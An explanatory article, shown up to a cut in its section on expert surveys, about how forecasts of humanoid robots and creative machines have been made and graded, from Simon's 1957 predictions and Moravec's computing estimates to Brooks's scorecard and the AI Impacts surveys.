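# Forecasts of when humanlike robots and creatively capable machines will arrive

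## What is being forecast, and how a forecast can be checked

Since the 1950s, forecasts about intelligent machines have tended to focus on two achievements. One is a robot that can do any manual work a person can. The other is a machine whose creative work matches that of the most gifted people. Researchers, companies, banks and people placing bets have all predicted dates for one or both, and many of those dates have now passed. Comparing the predicted year with the actual year is not enough to grade these forecasts, because forecasters have meant different things by "robot", "creative" and "arrive".

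### General-purpose robots and humanoid robots

A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks in places nobody has arranged for it, without anyone rebuilding or reprogramming it for each one. Most working robots cannot do this. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, describes a typical one, a factory arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times.

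In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) gave an early and detailed picture of the other kind, imagining a machine that would do for physical work what the personal computer does for data. It would cross flat floors, rough ground and stairs, find and handle most objects, and do jobs from light assembly to cleaning bathrooms. Each job would need its own software, so his first generation of robots falls a little short of the strict definition. He expected them to move on wheels because legs used too much power.

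A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or wheels. The word describes only shape, so a humanoid may be able to perform only one routine, and a general-purpose robot need not look human. Writers also use "general-purpose" loosely. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013), an Oxford study of which jobs computers could take over, applies the term to Baxter, a $22,000 factory robot that it says could manage only simple operations such as picking up and moving objects.

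Public shows make the confusion worse. In February 2026, the Chinese company Unitree's humanoids performed a martial arts routine with human performers at a televised gala in Beijing, which the newsletter Understanding AI called stunning. Such a routine is good evidence of balance and coordination but poor evidence that the same machine could empty a dishwasher, because handling objects takes more precision than moving about. As Rivière and Denain point out, a robot can be ten centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, calls such displays "humanoid theater" and complains that the "homes" in company videos are film sets with wide clear walkways and no people in them.

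### Creativity, everyday and exceptional

Exceptional creativity means work that is new to the world and ranks with the best human achievement in its field. Everyday originality is far more common, and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied the vocabulary for telling the two apart. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to produce ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. In her example, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, a thought that is new to her although Shakespeare had it first.

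Boden also distinguishes three ways of arriving at a new idea:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.
- Exploratory creativity finds something new inside an existing style. A street artist who draws fresh portraits every day is exploring.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style, so that people can think what they previously could not. Nobody reaches blank verse by writing more and more limericks; somebody has to alter the form first.

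None of these labels measures quality. Every portrait the street artist sells is also new in history, but very few belong in a museum. Boden discusses AARON, a drawing program that produced thousands of line drawings in one style, which were exhibited at galleries including the Tate. On her account, AARON was exploring a style it had been given. A visitor who admires one of the drawings has learned that the program can produce pleasing work, but not that it ranks with the best artists.

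Boden describes other programs that change their own rules at random and produce images nobody could have foreseen. In the cases she cites, a person picks the best images in each generation and the program breeds the next generation from them. She argues that making the transformations is relatively easy, but that it is hard to state aesthetic values clearly enough for a program to pick the images. A forecast about machine creativity therefore has to specify how much of the picking people may do.

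The forecasts of machine creativity that can be scored are about the quality of the machine's work. They do not have to settle whether a machine can "really" be creative. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, treats that as a philosophical question with no clear answer, and reaching a forecast date could not resolve it.

### Four kinds of arrival

A forecaster who writes that a robot "will arrive" in some year may mean a laboratory demonstration, a product on sale, reliable use without supervision, or mass adoption. A laboratory demonstration can precede mass adoption by decades. Brooks dates some of these events separately. He expected a robot that can get around just about any American home, with its steps and clutter, to appear as a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, as an expensive product no earlier than 2030, and as an affordable one no earlier than 2035.

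Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, blames many bad predictions on people who switch from one of these time scales to another. He estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically needs another twenty or more to spread, and hardware takes longer still. For example, Brooks first heard a talk on a self-driving car in 1987, and in 2026 the robotaxi company Waymo had licences for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars. He chose the examples himself and does not count technologies that spread faster, so his figures are more useful as a warning than as a rule.

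Take one forecast: "by the middle of 2026, a robot will fold household laundry." The grade depends on which event the forecaster meant.

| Event | A rule that would decide it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Folds common garments acceptably in a test, however slowly | Right |
| Product on sale | A private buyer can order one | Right |
| Reliable unsupervised use | Folds a family's mixed washing for a month with no remote help | Wrong |
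| Mass adoption | Works in one home in ten | Wrong |

The laboratory evidence is fairly strong. Rivière and Denain report that a system from Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, succeeded 95% of the time at folding t-shirts and shorts and 75% of the time with harder items such as jeans. The system is a robot foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to particular robot tasks. It also folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home.

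The American company Weave Robotics lists its laundry-folding robot, Isaac 0, at $7,999 or $450 a month. When the robot encounters a difficult garment or makes a mistake it cannot fix, a member of Weave's staff controls it remotely for five to ten seconds, according to eWeek's *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*. This is called teleoperation. Weave's next model, Isaac 1, works by itself "by default", with teleoperation when needed to guarantee that the job gets done, according to a company FAQ quoted by the blogger Reece (2026). Reece thinks a home robot is not ready unless it can work fully autonomously and in private. A New Atlas reviewer complained that much of Isaac 0's marketing was indistinguishable from that of a fully autonomous robot.

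A narrower rule would change the third row of the table. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics, which serves commercial laundries, ran a robot for 24 hours on more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. Unsupervised folding had therefore arrived for napkins, but "laundry" in a forecast could mean either napkins or a family's more varied washing.

### The forms a forecast takes

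Brooks published a list of dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them every year since. His notation covers the simpler forms of forecast. "BY 2030" means that the event will happen by that year, and the forecast fails if the year ends without it. "NET 2030", for "no earlier than", fails only if the event happens sooner, so the forecast is correct even if the event never happens. Brooks sometimes gives both dates. He expects dexterous robot hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040, and this forecast fails if they become so before 2030 or are still not so when 2040 ends. For the most distant events he writes NIML, "not in my lifetime", by which he means not before 2050.

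Surveys more often ask for probabilities. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, asked robotics researchers, AI researchers and readers of a news website when computers would match or beat the typical person in most professions. Each person gave the years by which they thought this had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The median, or middle, answers were 2033, 2065 and 2118 for the robotics researchers, and 2026, 2039 and 2060 for the news readers. The "median forecast" of such a survey usually means the median answer for the 50% date, which here is 2065 for the robotics researchers and 2039 for the news readers. A single forecaster's median year is the year by which that person thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened.

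One outcome can rarely prove a probability wrong. If 2026 ends without a machine of the kind Walsh described, that will not prove the news readers wrong, because they gave a 90% chance that it would arrive later. A fair check needs many forecasts from the same source. About 70% of the events to which a forecaster gave a 70% chance should have happened. A common way to score a single forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so misplaced confidence carries a heavy penalty.

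### The rule that decides

Checking a forecast requires a resolution criterion, a rule fixed in advance for deciding whether the forecast event has happened. Rivière and Denain's laundry task has a usable one. It lists the items (t-shirts, towels, trousers, sheets, sweaters), allows the robot up to ten times as long as an average person would take, and requires folding that an average person would find satisfactory. It excludes shirts that need unbuttoning first.

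Without such a rule, the grading standard can shift. In 2018 Brooks predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he meant cars that drive themselves. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, but Brooks counts three groups of people who support them: customer agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers who go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. Whether this is a driverless service depends on the prediction's wording. Brooks decided to count Waymo's version, which made his prediction easier to refute, and then in July 2026 declared the prediction correct anyway. His reasoning about Waymo's rate of growth is plausible, but he graded the prediction some 17 months before its deadline, so the grade is itself a forecast.

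A criterion also keeps a forecast from combining two predictions. The State of AI report, which publishes predictions and later grades them, once forecast that investment in humanoids would trail off as companies struggled to find products that customers wanted. Investment instead rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. State of AI's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* records a miss but notes that the doubts about the product may still prove right. It concludes that a robotics forecast should specify whether it concerns technical capability, repeat deployment, the economics of each unit or investors' interest.

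Creative work is harder to define. Frey and Osborne observe that creative values change over time and differ between cultures, so people would still disagree about whether a computer had been creative even if programmers managed to encode those values in it. Forecasters avoid this problem by using milestones that anyone can observe, such as a place on a bestseller list or a proof that solves an open mathematical problem. A bestseller list measures sales, which are not quite the same as creativity. A proof is a better test because its correctness does not depend on taste, although its importance might.

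### Why the two subjects travel together

Frey and Osborne's study did much to group manual skill with creativity as abilities that are hard to automate. They argued that computers could already take over almost any task for which enough data existed, apart from three engineering bottlenecks. These were perception and manipulation, which covers finger dexterity and work in cramped spaces; creative intelligence, which they measured by originality and knowledge of the fine arts; and social intelligence, which covers negotiation, persuasion and care. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained an algorithm to extend the judgement to 702. The study became famous for its estimate that 47% of American employment was at risk, but it also forecast which work would stay safe. Frey and Osborne thought the problems of perception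 and manipulation unlikely to be fully resolved within "the next decade or two", and they expected highly creative occupations to stay safe for a similar period.

They allowed for one way around the bottlenecks, which is to simplify the task. Kiva Systems, a warehouse robotics company that Amazon bought in 2012, solved the navigation problem by putting bar-code stickers on the floor. A robot that follows stickers may well replace a worker, but it is not a general-purpose robot, so a forecast about jobs can come true while a forecast about robots fails.

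Moravec's paradox suggests a different timetable. It holds that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as seeing and moving, but can easily do much of what people find hard. Moravec had seen this himself, as computers were proving theorems and solving calculus problems by 1965, but the best robot programs of the early 1970s needed hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. His explanation was that evolution has been perfecting sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it.

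Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, turned the paradox into a forecasting rule. People differ little in the skills that evolution has optimized most, and they mistake these small differences for a sign that the skills are easy. A wide gap between the typical person and the best, given equal training, therefore suggests that machines will master a skill sooner. Erdil expected machines to master the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, along with writing novels and making music and digital art, and to take longer to do the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Frey and Osborne expected both bottlenecks to last for decades, whereas Erdil considers exceptional creativity among the likelier abilities for machines to achieve first. He calls this picture speculative.

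The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything. His *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology in January 2026, argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Researchers ignore the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks fit the pattern because of how they were chosen. This is a serious objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to Erdil's version, which ranks tasks before the results are known and so can be proved wrong. Narayanan also gives a more practical warning about dates. Computer vision was a standard example of a task that was hard for machines until around 2012, when deep learning sharply improved object recognition using ideas that researchers had largely worked out in the 1980s, before Moravec published the paradox.

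## Dated predictions by individuals and how they turned out

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of artificial intelligence, first predicted when machines would be creative in a speech they prepared together. Simon delivered it in November 1957 at a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

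### Chess, a theorem and music by 1967

Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would:

- be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing;
- discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- write music that critics would accept as having considerable aesthetic value.

A fourth prediction, that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, has little to do with robots or creativity.

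The extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) show that Simon had little evidence for these predictions. He, Newell and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program that found proofs of mathematical theorems. Among other groups' computers, one played "a pretty fair game" of checkers, another designed small electric motors, and several could play basic chess. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed counterpoint that someone whose judgement Simon trusted found aesthetically interesting. Simon warned his audience that there were still very few successful programs like these. He was relying on a few early results and a sense that the field was moving fast, without a measured rate of progress to extrapolate from.

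The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that it was irresponsible to talk about machines that think, learn and create without carefully defining those words. Simon and Newell replied, as quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, that they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people, which made their claims bolder but no easier to check.

The chess prediction was the easiest to grade. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, so it took forty years instead of the predicted ten.

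The theorem prediction is harder to judge, because "discover" and "important" are both open to interpretation, but no computer had fulfilled it by 1967 under any reading. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove the four colour theorem, but they had planned the proof themselves. In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, but a person had posed it in the 1930s. AI systems have since proved far more important theorems.

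Simon did not say which critics would judge the music, or how many. When members of an internet mailing list looked for a program that matched his prediction in October 1997, Anders Sandberg (1997) proposed EMI, a composing program by David Cope. Sandberg thought it could fool at least some listeners in a "musical Turing test". That test differs from Simon's, because a listener can mistake a program's piece for a human composer's without finding considerable aesthetic value in it.

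### Simon on brains, hands and legs

Simon's best-known forecast is that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted the essay in a book. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker, traces it to 1960. That moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980, but machines could not do all human work by either date.

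The essay containing the sentence is more careful. The editors of a volume had asked Simon whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Langlois (2002) describes his answer in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*. Simon expected that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organisation. He thought it would be surprising if duplicating the brain's problem-solving took more than a decade, but that eyes, hands and legs were "much further" from replacement. These statements are consistent only if "much further" meant another ten or fifteen years.

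Simon then distinguished what machines could do from what people would use them for. In his example, computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Although computers are faster at both jobs, a firm gains most by using them for arithmetic, so it will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. By this reasoning, which economists call comparative advantage, people would keep jobs longest in work that requires adapting to rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, and in face-to-face services.

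Langlois, writing in 2002, thought that the predictions in Simon's essay had held up remarkably well. The ranking of jobs did, but the dates held up less well. Simon expected machines to master problem-solving before manual skill, decades before Moravec made that idea famous, but he still expected both within a working lifetime. He judged his own record more leniently than Langlois did. According to Langlois, Simon said in a 1994 interview with *Omni* magazine that all his predictions had come true except the one about chess.

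### Good's sliding date and Minsky's disputed one

In 1959, as Muehlhauser records, the British mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or until roughly 1972 to 1989. He expected such a machine to design a better one, after which people would hand over all the problems of science. In 1962 he predicted this intelligence explosion for 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. Good's descriptions of the machine varied a little, but his central date moved about fifteen years later between 1959 and 1970. The last of his windows closed in 2004 without such a machine.

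The most extravagant forecast of the period is attributed to Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. It would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level a few months later. Other researchers told Darrach that 15 years was more realistic. No such machine had appeared by 1978 or by 1985.

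Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Darrach described the robot, whose name was really Shakey, rolling down a corridor, finding a ramp and using it to push a block off a platform. Bert Raphael, one of the project's leaders, said the team had been changing computers throughout Darrach's visit and had never demonstrated anything for him. The article also gives Alan Turing's first name as Ronald.

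The quotation therefore should not be counted among Minsky's predictions, but he did write in his 1967 book that he was convinced the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation." If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that forecast expired in the 1990s. He later preferred a remark by his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent machine was anywhere from four to four hundred years away. In 1978 a reporter quoted McCarthy as saying that domestic robots were five to 500 years off, a range that runs to 2478 and so has not expired.

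### Moravec's arithmetic

After about 1973, few experts offered dates. Muehlhauser's collection contains only three forecasts of human-level machines published between 1971 and 1992, two of them by Moravec. All three start from computing power, which is measurable and was falling in price at a fairly steady rate. Moravec developed the method in two books, *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999).

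1. **Estimate the retina.** The nerve tissue at the back of the eye picks out edges and movement, which robot vision programs also do, so the two can be compared. The retina makes about a million such detections at once and repeats them about ten times a second. A program needs about 100 computer instructions for each. Multiplying 1,000,000 by 10 by 100 gives a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
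2. **Scale up to the brain.** The brain has roughly 100,000 times the retina's volume. If the rest of its tissue works about as hard, matching it takes 100 million MIPS.
3. **Extrapolate hardware prices.** Moravec's dates assume that an affordable robot's computer becomes about thirty times more powerful each decade. That is five doublings in ten years, or one every two years.
4. **Read off the robots.** Each decade's computer matches the nervous system of a more capable animal, and a generation of universal robots follows.

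| Generation | Date | Computing power (MIPS) | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2010 | 3,000 | Lizard | Moves, sees and handles objects in ordinary places |
| Second | 2020 | 100,000 | Mouse | Learns from success and failure |
| Third | 2030 | 3 million | Monkey | Rehearses actions in a mental model of the world |
| Fourth | 2040 | 100 million | Human | Reasons abstractly |

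A strength of the method is that large errors in the first two steps hardly change the date. *Mind Children* had put the brain at 10 million MIPS rather than 100 million, but at one doubling every two years, a factor of ten changes the date by less than seven years. The doubling time matters more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gives a doubling time of eighteen months for processor speed and says it used to be two years. Going from 1,000 MIPS to 100 million takes about 17 doublings, so the wait is 25 years at the faster rate and 33 at the slower one.

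Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2025 for $1,999, performs about 100 trillion simple arithmetic operations a second. Arithmetic operations are not quite the same as instructions, but by Moravec's rough measure a consumer product had reached human-level computing power fifteen years earlier than his table predicted.

In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, Moravec predicted that by 2010 there would be mobile robots as big as people that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Robot vacuum cleaners were common by then, but each did a single chore and none was as big as a person. In mid-2026 Brooks still knew of no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house. Moravec's first generation of robots is therefore sixteen years late, although the computing power for the fourth is already on sale.

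Moravec wrongly assumed that robots mainly lacked computing power. He wrote in the same article that arms adequate for manual work already existed and that the artificial brain held robots back. He calculated how much computing power a suitable program would need, but nobody had written that program. In a 1963 article that Muehlhauser quotes, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had already observed that even if engineers had as many circuit elements as the brain has neurons, they would not know how to connect them.

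Moravec may also have been wrong about the arms. Brooks wrote in 2018 that widely used robot hands had not improved in forty years. Teleoperation can partly show whether a robot's body or its control software is the problem, because a person replaces the software while the body stays the same. When a Weave employee takes over a laundry robot for a few seconds and gets it past a difficult garment, the problem is evidently the software rather than the arms. But Brooks thinks no current robot has the force sensing to lift a frail person out of a bath, even with a person at the controls.

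### Kurzweil's 2029 and RoboCup's 2050

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, also extrapolates from computing power. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would be able to beat a chess champion by 1998, according to the NZ Herald, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. He had an advantage over Simon and Newell because he could extend a trend in chess ability itself. Chess players have numerical ratings, and by 1990 chess programs had been improving on the same scale for years.

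No such scale exists for Kurzweil's larger forecast. The Herald's article, from about 2014, reports his prediction that by 2029 computers will understand language, learn from experience and outsmart even the most intelligent humans. In The Independent's *Computers 'to match human brains by 2030'*, he says only that machines might equal the human mind by the 2020s. In *The Virtual Thomas Edison*, he describes machines that bring their own inventions to people's attention, and says that the line between human and machine creativity will then begin to blur. These are three separate events, so someone grading the forecast at the end of 2029 will have to choose between them, and the choice could determine the grade. To his credit, Kurzweil has kept the date nearly fixed, whereas Good's moved later.

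Outside checks on futurists' predictions are rare. The blog Cold Takes reports looking "pretty far and wide" for systematic ones and finding little. Kurzweil is an exception, because his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contains well over a hundred short predictions for 2009 and a similar list for 2019. He graded the 2009 list himself and reported that 86% were correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford, asked volunteers to grade the same list, and they rated fewer than half of the predictions true or mostly true. A larger group graded the 2019 list in 2020 and judged more than half of it plainly false. The volunteers were not experts in every field they graded, and many of the predictions were loosely worded, but the gap between his grade and theirs is too wide for a few hard cases to explain.

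The founders of RoboCup, an international robot football competition that began in 1997, set a goal for a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the most recent World Cup winners under FIFA's official rules by the middle of the century. Nobody attached a probability to this goal, so missing it in 2050 would not show that anyone had forecast badly. It is still an excellent resolution criterion because it specifies the opponent, the rules, the body shape and the absence of human control, and needs no panel of graders.

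RoboCup's humanoid teams have so far played mainly against each other, with fewer players on smaller pitches. Winning the match against humans would require running, balance, teamwork and robots safe enough to tackle a person at speed. Only goalkeeping and throw-ins would require much use of the hands, so a winning team might be no better than today's robots at manual tasks such as folding a fitted sheet.

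### Brooks's scorecard

When Brooks published his list on 1 January 2018, he promised to review it every year until 2050, just after his 95th birthday, so "not in my lifetime" is tied to that year. He based his dates on how far each technology had already been developed, rather than on how much computing a robot needs, as Moravec had. In the original post, he considers a thing "a long, long way off" if nobody has demonstrated it in a laboratory, even if the physics allows it, and still a long way off if it exists only as a prototype. He expects it before too long only if versions are already in wide use and the remaining work is gradual improvement.

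The list has five entries about robots doing physical or domestic things, and in 2026 they stood as follows.

| Robot | Forecast made in 2018 | Position in mid-2026, according to Brooks |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands, generally available | No earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | Open. Suction grippers are much better, jointed hands only slightly |
| Finds its way around almost any American home | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | No demonstration yet |
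| Helps elderly people with several tasks, such as bathing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Called correct early |
| Carries a parcel from the vehicle to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployed no earlier than 2028 | No demonstration. Deployment date called correct early |
| Seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Open |

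He judged the two 2028 predictions about eighteen months early, because more than eight of the ten years had passed without visible progress. He is very probably right, because a robot that bathes people and helps them in and out of bed would have to go from no reliable demonstration to real use by the end of 2027.

Eight of the nine dates in those five entries are "no earlier than" dates, which are easy to get right. Even someone who believed that home robots would never arrive could have agreed with all eight. Brooks wrote "I hope!" beside the ninth, which predicts dexterous hands by 2040.

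Brooks does not always treat these dates as lower limits. In mid-2026 he wrote that his 2030 and 2035 dates for home robots were "in real danger" because nobody had shown even a laboratory version. Under his own rules, a "no earlier than" date is not wrong if the robots arrive later, so he evidently also had a rough idea of when they would come. By that standard he has been too hopeful. Brooks (2026) acknowledges this in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, writing that the predictions held up pretty well but that overall he was "a little too optimistic". He gave a plain date in one entry outside the table, which predicted that conversational agents that keep long-term context and avoid repetitive patterns would be in use in 2025. He marked himself wrong on that prediction.

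A lower limit can still be informative if other people expect the event sooner. Many readers in 2018 thought the list very pessimistic, and a robot butler in 2024 would have proved Brooks wrong. The eight dates show that he was right to doubt the optimists, but they are weak evidence of whether he knows when the robots will arrive.

Brooks is also the only grader, and he allows for changed definitions. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases where something looks like the promised achievement but is not, usually because people are helping out of sight. The category is reasonable, and he applied the looser meaning when grading driverless taxis, which counted against him. With home robots, however, the adjustment protected his forecast. In 2018 he specified only "a robot that can navigate around just about any US home". By January 2026 he was excluding small four-legged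 robots, which can scramble up steps, because they are unsafe around children and can do nothing else useful. A householder might well agree, but the exclusion was not in the original forecast.

Brooks's standards also shift a little between updates. In January 2026 he reported that a few laboratories had demonstrated robots doing single tasks for elderly people. In mid-2026 he wrote that there was no "solid" demonstration of even one such task, meaning one that works repeatedly. His original 2018 post has the first driverless taxi service no earlier than 2022, while the mid-2026 table has 2021. An outside grader working from the 2018 text would catch such things and would have no commercial stake. Brooks founded Robust AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he is scoring the prospects of rival designs.

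A list like this also omits whatever its author did not think to forecast. Brooks names SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as his big surprise, but his tables do not record the miss because he had made no prediction about it. The rocket had flown 46 times when he wrote the list and 582 times eight years later, a growth rate of 38% a year that he calls very high for any complex technology.

Brooks's newer forecasts are harder to score. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he expects that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036", based on his argument against current ways of learning dexterity from data. He later added that dexterity might improve markedly and still be pathetic. The forecast specifies no task or success rate, so he and a robot company could look at the same hand in 2036 and both claim to be right. He also expects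 the meaning of "humanoid" to widen to include machines with wheels, three arms or suction cups, which would make the dispute harder to settle.

### Are the dates always twenty years away?

Several forecasts in this history looked 15 to 24 years ahead. Simon gave twenty years in 1960. Good gave twenty, then sixteen, then twenty-four. Darrach's other sources said 15, and so in effect did Kurzweil in 2014. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for this pattern in a collection of published predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years ahead, and the paper reported the same tendency among experts and non-experts.

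A horizon of about twenty years is suspiciously convenient because it is close enough to interest an audience or a funder, but far enough off that few people will remember the forecast when its date arrives. If forecasters were responding to evidence, the typical horizon should shrink as the event came nearer, or at least change when the field had a good or bad decade. Simon and Newell were exceptions, allowing only ten years for their milestones, as was Moravec, whose fourth generation of robots was forty years away when he wrote *Robot*.

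Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts is invalid. In 2016 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts noticed that the published data did not classify anyone as an expert or a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, for instance by appealing to an expert's authority. The clustering of dates does not depend on that column, so the error does not affect it. But people still wrongly cite the paper as proof that experts know no more than anyone else about when AI will arrive.

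*AI prediction case study 1*, which examines the plans for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop where artificial intelligence got its name, argues that famous journalists, chief executives and physicists are generally no better at predicting AI than anyone else, however eminent they are in their own work. It bases this on general research into human judgement, not on a count of AI forecasts that came true.

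Muehlhauser raises a different problem, which also affects the clustering. He sorted 65 individual forecasts from a later version of the collection and found that 46 came from three sources. Five were by the earliest AI scientists, 18 came from a close circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. The contractors who assembled the original collection worked for an institute that one of those futurists had co-founded, and they collected the predictions that were easiest for them to find. Muehlhauser suspects they might have collected a fairly different set of dates if they had moved among machine learning researchers instead.

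## Surveys of experts on physical and creative milestones

A survey can reduce the selection problem that Muehlhauser found in the collection of individual forecasts. The organisers choose whom to invite before they know anyone's views, ask everyone the same questions, and can count how many declined to answer.

### Early panels

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They used the Delphi method, which RAND researchers had developed for questions that no existing data could settle. It works in rounds:

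1. Panellists fill in a questionnaire separately, and nobody learns who gave which answer.
2. The organisers send everyone the median answer and the range that contains the middle half of the answers.
3. Panellists may change their answers. Those who stay outside the range give their reasons, which the organisers pass on without names.
4. After several rounds, the organisers report the final median.

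Anonymity stops a famous or forceful panellist from swaying the rest. But the feedback shows everyone the middle of the group's answers, which encourages them to move towards it. If the answers are closer together at the end, the panellists may have learned from one another or simply conformed.

Gordon and Helmer's panel on automation expected robots to be in widespread use by about 1988 for jobs such as refuse collection, housework and sewer inspection. Cameras on remote-controlled crawlers did become a normal way to inspect sewers, but no robot was doing general housework in 1988, and none does it reliably now. The forecast was wrong by decades for housework, but it is hard to grade as a whole because it gave one date for three jobs of very different difficulty.

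The panel expected that by about 1990 a machine would understand a standard IQ test printed in English and score above 150. No machine could take such a test then. This forecast was the panel's closest to a creative milestone, but a high score would have shown problem-solving ability rather than exceptional creativity, because every question in an IQ test has a known answer.

In 1973 Oscar Firschein and three colleagues surveyed specialists in artificial intelligence about possible products. These included a household robot servant and a system that would do creative work in art, literature and mathematics, neither of which was on sale by the end of the century.

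### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest modern surveys come from AI Impacts, the research group that Katja Grace helped found. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, held in 2016. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) describes the second, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third.

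| Round | People invited | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | About 4,271 authors from the same two conferences | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 18,459 authors from six conferences and journals | 2,778 | 15% |

Most of the people invited did not reply, which would distort the results if their views differed from the respondents'. The organisers tried to prevent this by keeping the invitations vague about the subject and, in 2023, by paying each respondent $50. They also compared the two groups and found that in 2023 researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to answer. This probably had little effect on the results, because neither citations nor seniority made much difference to when people expected human-level machines.

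Forecasts varied widely with where respondents had studied. In 2016, those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those who had taken theirs in North America expected it in 74 years. By 2023, the gap between Asia and everywhere else had shrunk to 11 years. No one has shown that either group had information the other lacked.

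The surveys also asked when narrower milestones would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve each one within a year if it chose to. To keep the survey short, the organisers asked each person about only a few milestones. In 2016 only 30 people estimated a date for folding laundry and 27 for writing a bestseller, so a few unusual answers could have moved those dates. In 2023 each milestone received about 250 estimates.

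Grace and her co-workers combine these answers into a single date. Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's points to show how that person's probability rises over time. They then average the curves and report the year in which the average reaches 50%.

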